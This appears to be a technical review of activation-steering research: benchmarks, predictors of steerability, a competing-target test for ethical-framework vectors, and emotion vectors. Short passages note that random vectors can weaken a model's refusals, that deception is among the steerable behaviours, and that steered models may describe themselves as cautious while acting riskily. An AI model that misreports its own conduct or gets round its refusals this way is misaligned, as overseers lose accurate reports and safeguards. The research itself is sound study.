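Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, tested steering on 512 concepts in five classes of roughly a hundred each. The classes are fears (e.g. of marriage or bacteria), attachments to places (e.g. Cairo), personas (e.g. Einstein), experts (e.g. number theorists) and moods (e.g. overjoyed).

The contrast for each concept uses 400 short statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Each prompt asks for the model's thoughts on one statement. Half of the prompts also begin with an instruction that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

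To test a vector, the researchers ask the steered model the same five questions for every concept in a class. One of the questions for fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?", and the model has to answer in 20 words or fewer. GPT-4o marks each answer 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The model answers each question at several steering strengths, and only the best mark counts. A concept's score is the average over its five questions, and a class's score is the average over its concepts.

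These scores are average marks, although *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes them as the percentage of concepts steered successfully. A score of 60 per cent could mean that three fifths of the concepts passed every question, or that every concept passed three questions out of five.

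The marking is generous in picking the best strength separately for each question, since a person using a slider sets one strength and leaves it there. Twenty-word answers are also too short to show whether a persona would last for a page or a longer text would stay coherent. A mark for one concept doesn't show whether the vector would have moved a similar concept just as much.

A yes-or-no mark can also hide ambiguity in the concept. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered a model towards "aesthetician", it answered as a skincare expert. But that concept belongs to a class meant to cover academic fields, where the word more naturally means a philosopher of art.

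### How much depends on one token

Davarmanesh and colleagues used the benchmark to examine which token's activation to record. In the chat format of Llama 3.1 8B, every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. None of these tokens is related to marriage or Cairo, but attention can carry information from the instruction into any of them. The earlier experiment always recorded the activation at the marker that closes the header.

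The table gives scores in per cent for RFM vectors on this model. The first four columns of figures each use one token throughout.

| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Attention-guided token | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Places | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
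| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

No single token suits every class of concept. Switching from the closing marker to the opening one raised the figure for fears from 10.3 to 74.5 per cent but lowered the figure for moods from 99.0 to 72.5 per cent. The best token can also differ from layer to layer, and with four tokens and 32 layers there are 4³² combinations, far too many to test.

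Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token using attention, which measures how much each token draws on each earlier one. At every layer, they pick whichever of the four tokens draws most on the instruction that calls up the concept. This raised the average from 49.3 per cent with the closing marker to 78.2 per cent.

A builder who can't read a model's attention can still get part of that improvement by trying all four tokens and using the best single one for each class. This would give an average of 73.5 per cent, and the attention-guided choice does clearly better than that only for experts.

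The remaining improvement comes from the labels. Ordinary training labels every prompt that contains the instruction as 1 and every other prompt as 0. But an instruction to act afraid of snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction, so that prompts on which the instruction had little effect count for less. With these soft labels, the average reached 94.8 per cent. They tried a wider range of strengths with soft labels than with ordinary ones, but using the wider range with ordinary labels barely changed the scores.

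The third step of the full method selects which layers to steer. It did not affect the 94.8 per cent figure, because steering nearly every layer worked best on this model.

The choice of token also mattered for simpler vectors. Using attention to choose it raised the average for difference in means from 42.1 to 74.4 per cent. Soft labels are less dependable. On Llama 3.1 70B they lowered the average from 83.0 to 72.5 per cent, and they did slightly better only after Davarmanesh and colleagues tripled the data. On Llama 3.3 70B they helped with either amount of data.

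A failed attempt to steer a concept shows only that one vector failed, so a builder should try other tokens, layers and strengths before calling the concept unsteerable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.5 per cent on fears with better vectors. Someone who had tested only the closing marker would have concluded that steering can give the model almost any mood but hardly any fear.

### Whether some kinds of concept are easier

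*When is Your LLM Steerable?* reports much lower success rates than the benchmark. Fan and colleagues steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using up to 45 steering strengths, which produced 1.42 million answers. A judge model sorted the answers into those with too little of the concept, those that succeeded, and those too damaged to answer the prompt. Between 11 and 23 per cent succeeded, depending on the model and the extraction method.

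The gap exists mainly because this average includes every strength, even those that did nothing or destroyed the text. Someone setting the slider at random would get roughly this average, while the benchmark uses the best setting for each question. A sensible user would get a result somewhere in between.

Fan and colleagues also found that some concepts have a wider range of useful strengths than others. With some, a small increase in strength took the output from no effect to broken text, while others allowed a gradual change. A concept with a narrow range makes a poor slider even if its best setting works perfectly. *Look Before You Steer*, a 2026 paper on SAE features, likewise treats steerability as a matter of degree, counting a feature as steerable if a strength of 3 or less is enough.

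The evidence conflicts on whether the kind of concept predicts steering success. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, surface formatting such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates, at 7 to 15 per cent. Conversational moves, such as asking a clarifying question, had rates of 13 to 30 per cent, and personas, topics and overall style had rates of 13 to 27 per cent.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that formatting reached some of the highest peak scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for undesirable behaviours such as deception, 67.1 for stock characters such as pirates, and 51.4 for public figures, which did worst. They conclude that steering can amplify dispositions already in a model but does not easily add knowledge, such as the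 details of Marie Curie's life.

That explanation is plausible, but the 512-concept benchmark counts against it. On the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores for personas such as Einstein rose from 62.5 to 93.6 per cent when only the extraction method changed, which can't have added biographical knowledge to the model. The two tests aren't equivalent, since a 20-word answer in Einstein's manner requires less knowledge than a longer one. Still, Bas and Novak used one layer and one way of extracting vectors, which may partly explain their weak results for public figures.

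### Separation along the steering direction

How cleanly the two sets of recorded activations separate is a better guide than the type of concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each covering one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun built a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of answers and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between the two options on 500 other questions.

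To measure separation, Braun finds each recorded activation's position along the steering vector and calculates the *discriminability index*:

*d′ = |mean position with − mean position without| ÷ √(average of the two variances)*

In the earlier formality example, the two formal answers lie at 5.3 and 3.3 along the formality direction, and the two casual answers at 2.3 and 0.3. The means are 3 apart and each set has a variance of 1, so *d′* is 3. If the answers in each set were three times as far from their mean, the variance would be 9 and *d′* would fall to 1. The formal and casual answers would then overlap, even though the steering vector would be the same.

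Across the 36 behaviours, those with a higher *d′* tended to have a larger steering effect and fewer questions on which the vector backfired. Braun found the same for *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel out when averaged into the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable sets.

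Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

*SNR = (length of v)² ÷ (total variance with + total variance without)*

This measure resembles *d′* but counts the spread in every dimension instead of only along the steering vector. In the formality example, it is 9 ÷ (2 + 2) = 2.25. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models. For all the models together, the correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between layers, and also after controlling for differences between datasets.

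These measures can be computed with a little arithmetic on activations that the builder has to record anyway, without generating any steered text.

These measures also seem to reflect the quality of the vector more than the nature of the concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction, added interference from other concepts, and extracted vectors as usual. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched the true direction. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If real models work similarly, a low ratio is a reason to improve the contrast or try another token before giving up on the concept. They caution that their results are correlations, so a third factor could cause both the separation and the steering.

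Bas and Novak found effectively no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the difference between the two sets of activations across their 50 behaviours. This looks like a contradiction, but they used the raw difference without dividing it by the spread, and the formality example shows how misleading that can be. They also measured how strongly the steered answers showed a trait rather than how much steering had changed the answers, so a trait that the model already showed would have looked easy to steer.

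A more serious difference is that Bas and Novak judged open-ended writing, while Braun used multiple-choice questions, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Separation is therefore a well-supported predictor of whether a vector can change a model's choice between two given answers. It is much less clear whether separation predicts success in open-ended writing, which is what most users would want to control.

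The direction along which the builder measures separation also matters. In Braun's less steerable sets, the activations overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained classifier could still find a direction that separated them. With thousands of dimensions, a classifier can nearly always find one, so its accuracy is a poor test of steerability.

### Linear accessibility

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the model's own output step in place of a trained classifier. The *logit lens*, an older technique for studying models, applies this step to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The *linear accessibility score* of a layer is the share of prompts for which this early reading gives the right answer:

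*A(layer) = prompts whose top token is correct ÷ all prompts*

Suppose the prompts are of the form "Paris is the capital of". If the lens gives the right country for 30 prompts out of 100 at layer 22, the score at that layer is 0.30. A concept's overall score is its highest score across all layers.

Billa compared this score with the effect of steering on 24 concepts, each with two one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and hot or cold. The concepts had similar sentence templates and equal numbers of examples for each answer. For each concept, Billa added a difference-in-means vector at every layer and recorded the largest increase in the target word's probability. The rank correlation between the score and this increase was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

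The score requires no training. Billa estimates that calculating it adds about 10 per cent to the computation needed to run each prompt, and takes around one-thirtieth of the computation needed to try steering at every layer of a 32-layer model. Billa's rule of thumb is that steering will have almost no effect if the score stays below 0.05 at every layer, and will probably work if it exceeds 0.1. A builder can compute the score on a smaller model first, because scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted steering effects on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a rank correlation of 0.85.

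The high correlations are partly due to concepts that scored almost zero and that steering barely affected. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher on the other three. The high correlations also depended on matching the concepts carefully. When Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. The concepts a product might offer on its sliders would differ in these ways.

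The test also covers only single-token answers. On Gemma 2 2B, steering between positive and negative sentiment raised the probability of the target word by just 0.019, although sentiment is among the easiest things to steer in open-ended text. The score measures whether a vector can make the model choose the word "positive", not whether it can make the model write positively. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that steering will fail for grief or deference, which a model can express in many ways.

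### Absent, present and usable concepts

When linear accessibility is low, the concept may be missing from the activations or present in a form that the output step can't use. To tell which, Billa trains a small network to correct the activation before it is converted into probabilities. If the corrected activation gives the right answer and the original doesn't, Billa infers that the information is present but not yet in a form the output step can use.

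| Concept at a given layer | Accuracy with trained correction | Linear accessibility | Billa's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | Low | No method can steer it there |
| Present but not tied to output | High | Low | Difference in means fails, but other methods may work |
| Present and usable | High | High | Difference in means works |

For geographical facts in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy reached 100 per cent with the correction, compared with 28 per cent for the model's own output step at its best layer. By layer 11 of 26, the correction gave the right answer for more than half of the prompts in three of Billa's five main task types. Without it, all five types still scored zero in the middle of the model, and steering there had almost no effect. When Billa tried to steer the model from London to Paris, steering at the middle layer again had no effect, but at layer 22 the model completed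 "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

The middle case is the least certain of the three. The correcting network has about 2.4 million trainable parameters and learns from examples of the task, so it may compute some answers itself instead of extracting them from the activation. Billa also suggests that SAE features could steer concepts in this state, but hasn't tested that.

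The next word in a factual sentence seems to become readable only near the end of the model, but Billa's results don't mean that every concept should be steered at late layers. A vector for a mood or a persona has to influence many later words and can usefully act earlier. On the 512-concept benchmark, Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B drew most on the concept's instruction between about layers 5 and 20 of 32. A builder who finds a concept absent or unusable at one layer still needs to check the others.

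### Prompts that move the wrong way

Even a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on particular prompts. In Braun's experiments, steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

Braun tried to fix this by adding instructions, worked examples or both to the training prompts. The seven kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors performed about equally well. Each still shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with all of them, so Braun thinks the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may not capture.

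This result is less encouraging than the finding that a different token can rescue hundreds of concepts. Braun tested one model from 2023, at one layer and mostly at one strength, so other settings might have worked better. Still, the results show that rewriting the contrast doesn't reliably fix poor steering.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. For any one text, the ideal change leads from its current activation to the activation it would have if it expressed the concept. A steering vector averaged over many texts points partly in this direction and partly sideways. The sideways part overlaps with other concepts, and it can help or hinder steering depending on which of those concepts the text contains.

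Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts by gradually removing the sideways part. The concept took more strength to appear, but the text stayed coherent for longer. So the sideways part isn't simply an error to remove.

They also argue that nobody can reliably tell from the ideal line alone whether the sideways part will help. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same change. For example, suppose three concepts in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A change of (1, 1) could be one unit of the third concept, or one unit each of the first two. In their experiments, texts with similar ideal lines were no more likely to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

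Individual outcomes become more predictable once the model starts writing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* describes a classifier that compares steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens and predicts whether the full answer will show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. For difference-in-means vectors and concepts it hadn't seen in training, it scored about 0.72 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. It was best at recognising answers that would become incoherent. A product could use such a classifier to stop a bad answer early and retry at a different steering strength.

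Steering can also weaken when the prompt changes. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering vectors had less effect when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors carried over best to new prompts when the unsteered model already tended to behave as intended. Users write their own instructions and often want something the model doesn't do by default, so a provider that tests a control only on its own questions will probably overestimate how well the control works.

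## Testing whether a vector controls the concept it is named after

A steering vector can have a clear effect and still not control the concept it is named after. Suppose someone builds a vector from an instruction to reason like the philosopher Kant and labels it "Kantian". If adding the vector makes the model appeal to ethical principles of every kind, a user who asked for Kantian reasoning gets a mixture of theories and may never notice.

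### Why beating random vectors isn't enough

Researchers usually test a vector by comparing the steered model with the unsteered model and with the same model steered by random vectors of equal length. If the steered model outperforms both, the vector changes the output, and the change depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. But random vectors have nothing to do with ethics, so this comparison can't show whether a vector meant to produce Kantian reasoning does so or only produces ethical reasoning in general.

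Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, trace the problem to the pair of instructions used to compute the vector. Unlike a neutral instruction, an instruction to apply Kantian ethics requires an ethical framework and also specifies which one. Subtracting the neutral activations leaves both differences in the vector.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, built a vector from moral questions that mention a rule and moral questions that mention consequences. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it moved the model's verdicts about 2.3 times as far as two random vectors did. It also made the model favour "acceptable" over "unacceptable" whichever framing a question used, so it may partly be a vector for approval. Shi responds to this objection with ten dilemmas where the two framings call for opposite verdicts. Steering changed three verdicts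 under the rule framing and none under the consequence framing, which is some evidence against a general push towards approval. Shi acknowledges that ten dilemmas is a small sample. A vector for a competing framing would have been a more direct check.

Random vectors can also affect a model's behavior. In Xu and Sun's experiments, a random vector of the same length as the framework vectors lowered the score for utilitarian reasoning and left the Kantian score unchanged. Other researchers have found random vectors that weaken a model's refusals. In addition, more than one vector can produce much the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector usually changed the output only slightly.

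Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires. A questionnaire for depression should track depression better than it tracks anxiety, a requirement they call *discriminant validity*. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), one common test for this dates back to Campbell and Fiske in 1959.

### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun apply this idea to steering. Their *competing-target test* compares a vector with another built in the same way for a rival concept. They use Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism as the rivals. A Kantian judges an act by the rule behind it, while a utilitarian judges it by how much welfare results. Both may refuse to lie to a friend, the Kantian because lying uses the friend as a mere tool and the utilitarian because it would do more harm than good. If the lie would save a life, they disagree. Because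 the theories often agree on what to do, Xu and Sun score the reasons in an answer and ignore the verdict.

Xu and Sun built their vectors from 64 published dilemmas. For each theory, they took the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token between prompts with an instruction that defined the theory and prompts with a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons. They also tried principal component analysis and a linear probe, which gave almost the same directions. They then added the vectors at layer 20 of three models while the models answered eight new dilemmas.

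Another model, with 27 billion parameters, scored every answer for both theories. For each theory, it gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying that standard to the situation, and using it to support the conclusion. Merely naming a theory earned no points. The final score is the total divided by six, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

*Specificity* is how much more a vector raises its own concept's score than the rival vector does:

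*specificity(K) = Kantian score with v_K − Kantian score with v_U*

*specificity(U) = utilitarian score with v_U − utilitarian score with v_K*

The test uses the average of the two. In the invented scores below, both vectors look successful by the usual standard.

| Steering | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random vector | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.65 |
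| Utilitarian vector | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each vector raises the score for its own theory by 0.20, far more than the random vector does. But the utilitarian vector also raises the Kantian score by 0.15. Specificity is only 0.05 for each theory.

Averaging the two specificity values corrects for vectors of unequal strength. If the Kantian vector added another 0.10 to both scores, specificity would rise to 0.15 for the Kantian theory and fall to −0.05 for the utilitarian one, but the average would stay at 0.05. The correction is less exact when the extra strength affects one score more than the other.

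Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12, which is half a point on the six-point scale. Failing to find a difference that large wouldn't show that none exists, because eight dilemmas might be too few to reveal it. So they use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out a useful difference. They resample the dilemmas 10,000 times to estimate an upper bound on specificity with 95 per cent confidence. If the bound is below 1/12, and a second statistical test gives the same result, they conclude that any difference is too small to be useful. The vectors pass if specificity itself is at least 1/12 and reliably above zero, and any other result is treated as undetermined.

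The test also needs a positive control, in which the model is instructed to apply each theory. If those instructions didn't separate the two scores, the scoring could be at fault, and the steering results would mean little.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses "specificity" differently, to mean that steering leaves fluency, related behaviours and performance on unfamiliar inputs unharmed. A vector could meet this definition and still promote a different ethical theory from the one it is named after.

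### Results for ethical theories and tones

Instructions that named or defined a theory easily separated the two, raising that theory's score and lowering the other's in every model. The steering vectors moved both scores in the same direction. All eighteen configurations (three extraction methods at two strengths in each of three models) fell below the margin.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
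|---|---|---|---|
| Separation when the prompt names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Separation when the prompt defines the theory | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on steering specificity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Identical answers from both vectors, higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

The last row requires no judgement about ethics, because when the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce the same answer word for word, there is no difference to score. The two instructions never produced identical answers.

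One dilemma concerned a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When instructed to apply Kantian ethics, the model wrote about universal laws and treating the student as a means to an end, and scored 1 for Kantian reasoning and 0 for utilitarian reasoning. When steered with either vector, it kept almost all of its original answer, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

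The result held on 24 further dilemmas, and scoring with a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same conclusions. The two scorers agreed only weakly on how Kantian individual answers were (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34), so the conclusions are more reliable than any single score.

A more serious objection is that the main experiment may show only that two weak vectors are hard to tell apart. The higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the vector's *natural length*, which is the length of the average difference that the instruction made to the activations. On the new dilemmas, none of the eighteen configurations improved the score for its own theory enough to count as useful.

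Xu and Sun's other experiments partly address this. They repeated the comparison at the natural length and at twice that length, and did the same with vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones. The table gives the average specificity.

| Pair and strength | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, natural length | 0.03 (below margin) | 0.02 (undetermined) | 0.02 (undetermined) |
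| Theories, twice natural length | 0.06 (undetermined) | 0.14 (passes) | 0.05 (undetermined) |
| Tones, natural length | 0.05 (undetermined) | 0.17 (passes) | 0.11 (passes) |
| Tones, twice natural length | 0.28 (passes) | 0.22 (passes) | 0.28 (passes) |

At these strengths the test mostly can't rule out a useful difference between the theories, so "interchangeable" is too strong a word for the vectors at full strength. But any difference was at most about a sixth of what prompting achieved, and the same method separated the tones in all three models. The failure therefore seems to come more from the pair of concepts than from the method.

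Only one pair of vectors for the moral theories passed at twice the natural length, and it would also give users poor control. The utilitarian and Kantian vectors both lowered OLMo's utilitarian score, and the pair passed because the Kantian vector lowered it more. A user who turned up "utilitarian" would have got less utilitarian reasoning. The text also deteriorated beyond Xu and Sun's limits with at least one of the two vectors.

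### Shared and specific components

We can split any two vectors into a part they share and a part that tells them apart:

*s = (v_K + v_U) ÷ 2* and *d = (v_K − v_U) ÷ 2*

The Kantian vector is then *s + d* and the utilitarian vector is *s − d*. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with *v_K* = (4, 1) and *v_U* = (4, −1). The shared component *s* is then (4, 0) and the specific component *d* is (0, 1). Each vector has a squared length of 16 + 1 = 17, of which the specific component contributes 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Adding either vector moves the activation four units in the shared direction for every unit towards its own theory.

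The real vectors were similar to those in the example. Their average cosine similarity was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 in the example, and Xu and Sun found that the specific component made up 5 to 8 per cent of the squared length. For the two tones, the cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.5. If the tone vectors are about equally long, the specific component makes up 25 to 40 per cent of their squared length, which would explain why the tones separated so much better.

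The shared component seems to represent a general request to apply a framework. It was more similar to an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to a paragraph of unrelated text. Vectors for virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people also contained much of it. It also resembled the component shared by vectors for an economic and a legal perspective (cosine of about 0.7), so the request may not be specific to ethics.

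One remedy is to drop the shared component and steer along *d* alone. At its natural length, *d* did no better than a random vector. At higher strengths, it produced between a quarter and two fifths of the separation that prompting achieved, with acceptable text quality, while random vectors of similar length produced at most an eighth.

Part of the reason may be that an instruction stays in the text, where every later token can draw on it through attention. Xu and Sun replaced the last prompt token's activation at every layer with the activation that token has when the instruction is present. The model then gave the same next-token probabilities as it did with the instruction, but its full answers recovered at most a tenth of the separation.

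For more than two concepts, the equivalent remedy is to subtract the average of all the vectors from each one, which is called *centring*. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff compared vectors for 136 mathematical concepts. When every concept was contrasted with the same set of general mathematical texts, the average cosine between vectors for different concepts was 0.68 to 0.79. Centring reduced it to about zero. Strong steering with the uncentred vectors made a model write little except words such as "So" and "Therefore", so the part they shared was probably a style of mathematical argument. Even after centring, the vectors didn't reflect which of two concepts includes the other.

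*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) tests edits at points inside a model where the pathways for the two theories diverge. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the edits could raise the utilitarian share of answers from 62 to 84 per cent or lower it to 20 per cent. This share is the probability that the model names utilitarianism, divided by the combined probability that it names either theory. These results don't necessarily contradict Xu and Sun, because the two shares always add up to one and so can't show both kinds of reasoning increasing together. The measure also records which theory the model names, not how it reasons. In Vicuna, one of the three models tested, the edit meant to raise the utilitarian share lowered it from 81 to 61 per cent.

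### What a model reports and what it does

A vector can also change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-description with two psychological questionnaires and behaviour with two gambling tasks. In these tasks, the model chooses how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and risks losing its winnings if it goes too far.

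Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from four kinds of material and applied each in the same way to the questionnaires and the tasks. The table gives the median effect in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. They count an effect as real if it is above 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction.

| Material used to build the vector | Effect on questionnaire answers | Effect on choices in the tasks |
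|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Broad personality profiles | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 1.8 | 42.1 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 6.9 or 33.4, by questionnaire | 6.2 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people had a real effect in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 behavioural tests, even when the steering strength was raised. A builder following the usual advice would make this kind of vector for a "risk-taking" slider, and it would usually pass a test that consisted only of asking the model about itself.

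Vectors built from the model's own choices had a large effect on behaviour, but only 7 per cent of it carried over from one gambling task to the other, so they shouldn't be called "risk-taking" vectors either. Kocielnik and colleagues also removed the parts of the vectors that matched superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The vectors built from instructions, which had looked like an exception, kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 per cent for those built from the model's own choices.

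The directions that change a model's behaviour and its self-description are nearly perpendicular, so steering can change the two in opposite ways. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector for each, one pushing towards risk and the other towards caution. In 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions, so a steered model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

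*Don't Ask* (2026) reports that steering during a conversation moved models' numerical self-ratings in the expected direction for 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. Self-ratings are therefore useful evidence about how a model describes itself, but a builder who cares about how it behaves has to test it on tasks.

### Internal readouts and visible text

In Gangloff's study, the unsteered model reads the steered text to produce an internal measure, which is an easy way to check a vector. But the measure uses the same vector it is meant to check, and its results can differ greatly from what a reader sees in the text.

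Gangloff took unsteered answers to ordinary questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week, and inserted one sentence about a mathematical concept without naming it. This moved the readout by 0.15 standard deviations. A separate 72-billion-parameter model compared the edited and original texts and usually detected the difference. It scored them from −1 to 1, with positive scores meaning that the edited text was more about the concept, and the score was 0.33. When the inserted sentence was about an unrelated concept, the score was 0.01. Steering moved the readout further, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the score for steered texts was between 0.00 and 0.01. The model rated the steered and unsteered texts as the same in 95 to 98 per cent of comparisons.

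Inserting known sentences tests whether the judge is sensitive enough, since an insensitive judge could miss steering that worked. The test showed that when the text was already about a closely related concept, the judge credited genuine sentences only if they named the concept. Its failure to notice steering in such text therefore doesn't show whether the steering worked.

The likely explanation is that the direction for detecting a mathematical concept differs from the direction for writing about it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between each concept's vector and the direction that most raised the probability of its name was between −0.06 and 0.11. At very high strengths, the readout became misleading. Subtracting a concept's vector raised the concept's readout by at least 28 standard deviations instead of lowering it, and the text Gangloff inspected was incoherent.

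### A test protocol

These experiments suggest a fairly short procedure for anyone about to put a name on a steering control.

1. Choose the concepts that users are most likely to confuse with the intended one, such as politeness for a formality slider. Build a vector for each in the same way.
2. Before looking at any results, decide how large a difference would be useful.
3. Check that prompts for each concept separate the scores. If they don't, fix the scoring before testing any vector.
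4. Steer at every strength the control will offer, on prompts that played no part in building the vectors. Include unsteered and random-vector answers, and score every answer for every concept.
5. Calculate specificity with its upper bound. Also check that each vector raises its own concept's score.
6. Have people or a separate model judge the text, after testing them on passages with known sentences added. If the control is supposed to change conduct, test it on tasks.
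7. If a vector fails, remove the shared component and test again. If it still fails, rename the control after what it does, or use a prompt.

A provider with many sliders can arrange the fourth step as a grid, with a row for each steered concept and a column for each concept's score. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) did this for nine concepts, including religion and money. It changed which of a model's specialised sub-networks handled each token instead of adding vectors, but the grid works equally well for either method. Steering was most specific for the concepts that were easiest to steer.

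It is unclear how far the results on ethics extend to other methods or larger models. Xu and Sun tested simple vectors, mostly at one layer, in models of at most 9 billion parameters, and didn't try trained vectors or steering strengths that vary from token to token. They recorded activations only at the last token of the prompt, and the choice of token made a very large difference in the 512-concept experiments. A better vector might separate the theories, and a larger model might represent them more distinctly.

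Specificity may also vary between models of similar size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that a Llama model responded selectively to a vector for translating English into Spanish, while a Qwen model steered to put verbs in the past tense also responded to several other meaningful directions of the same magnitude. Both the models and the tasks differed, so either could explain the result. Outside researchers can settle such questions only for open-weight models.

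## Steering grief and other emotions

A slider labelled "grief" might make a chatbot mention death, sound mournful, treat the user as bereaved, or change the advice it gives. Its effects might also be no different from those of a "sadness" slider. Most of the relevant evidence comes from an April 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers built vectors for 171 emotions and used some of them to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

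### Building vectors for 171 emotions

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". The list includes "sad" and "grief-stricken" but not "grief". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 paragraph-long stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey grief through behaviour, bodily sensations, speech and setting.

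The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. The same centring reduced the overlap between vectors for mathematical concepts, but here it leaves in most of what grief shares with sadness, because stories about joyful, angry or proud characters lack it.

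The vectors still picked up some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and found the principal components *p₁*, *p₂* and so on that explain half of the variation there. They then removed the part of each vector that lay along those components:

*v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …*

For example, if activations had only two numbers, *v* were (3, 4), and the only neutral component were (1, 0), removing the part of *v* along that component would leave (0, 4). The main findings held without this step.

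### Grief among the other emotions

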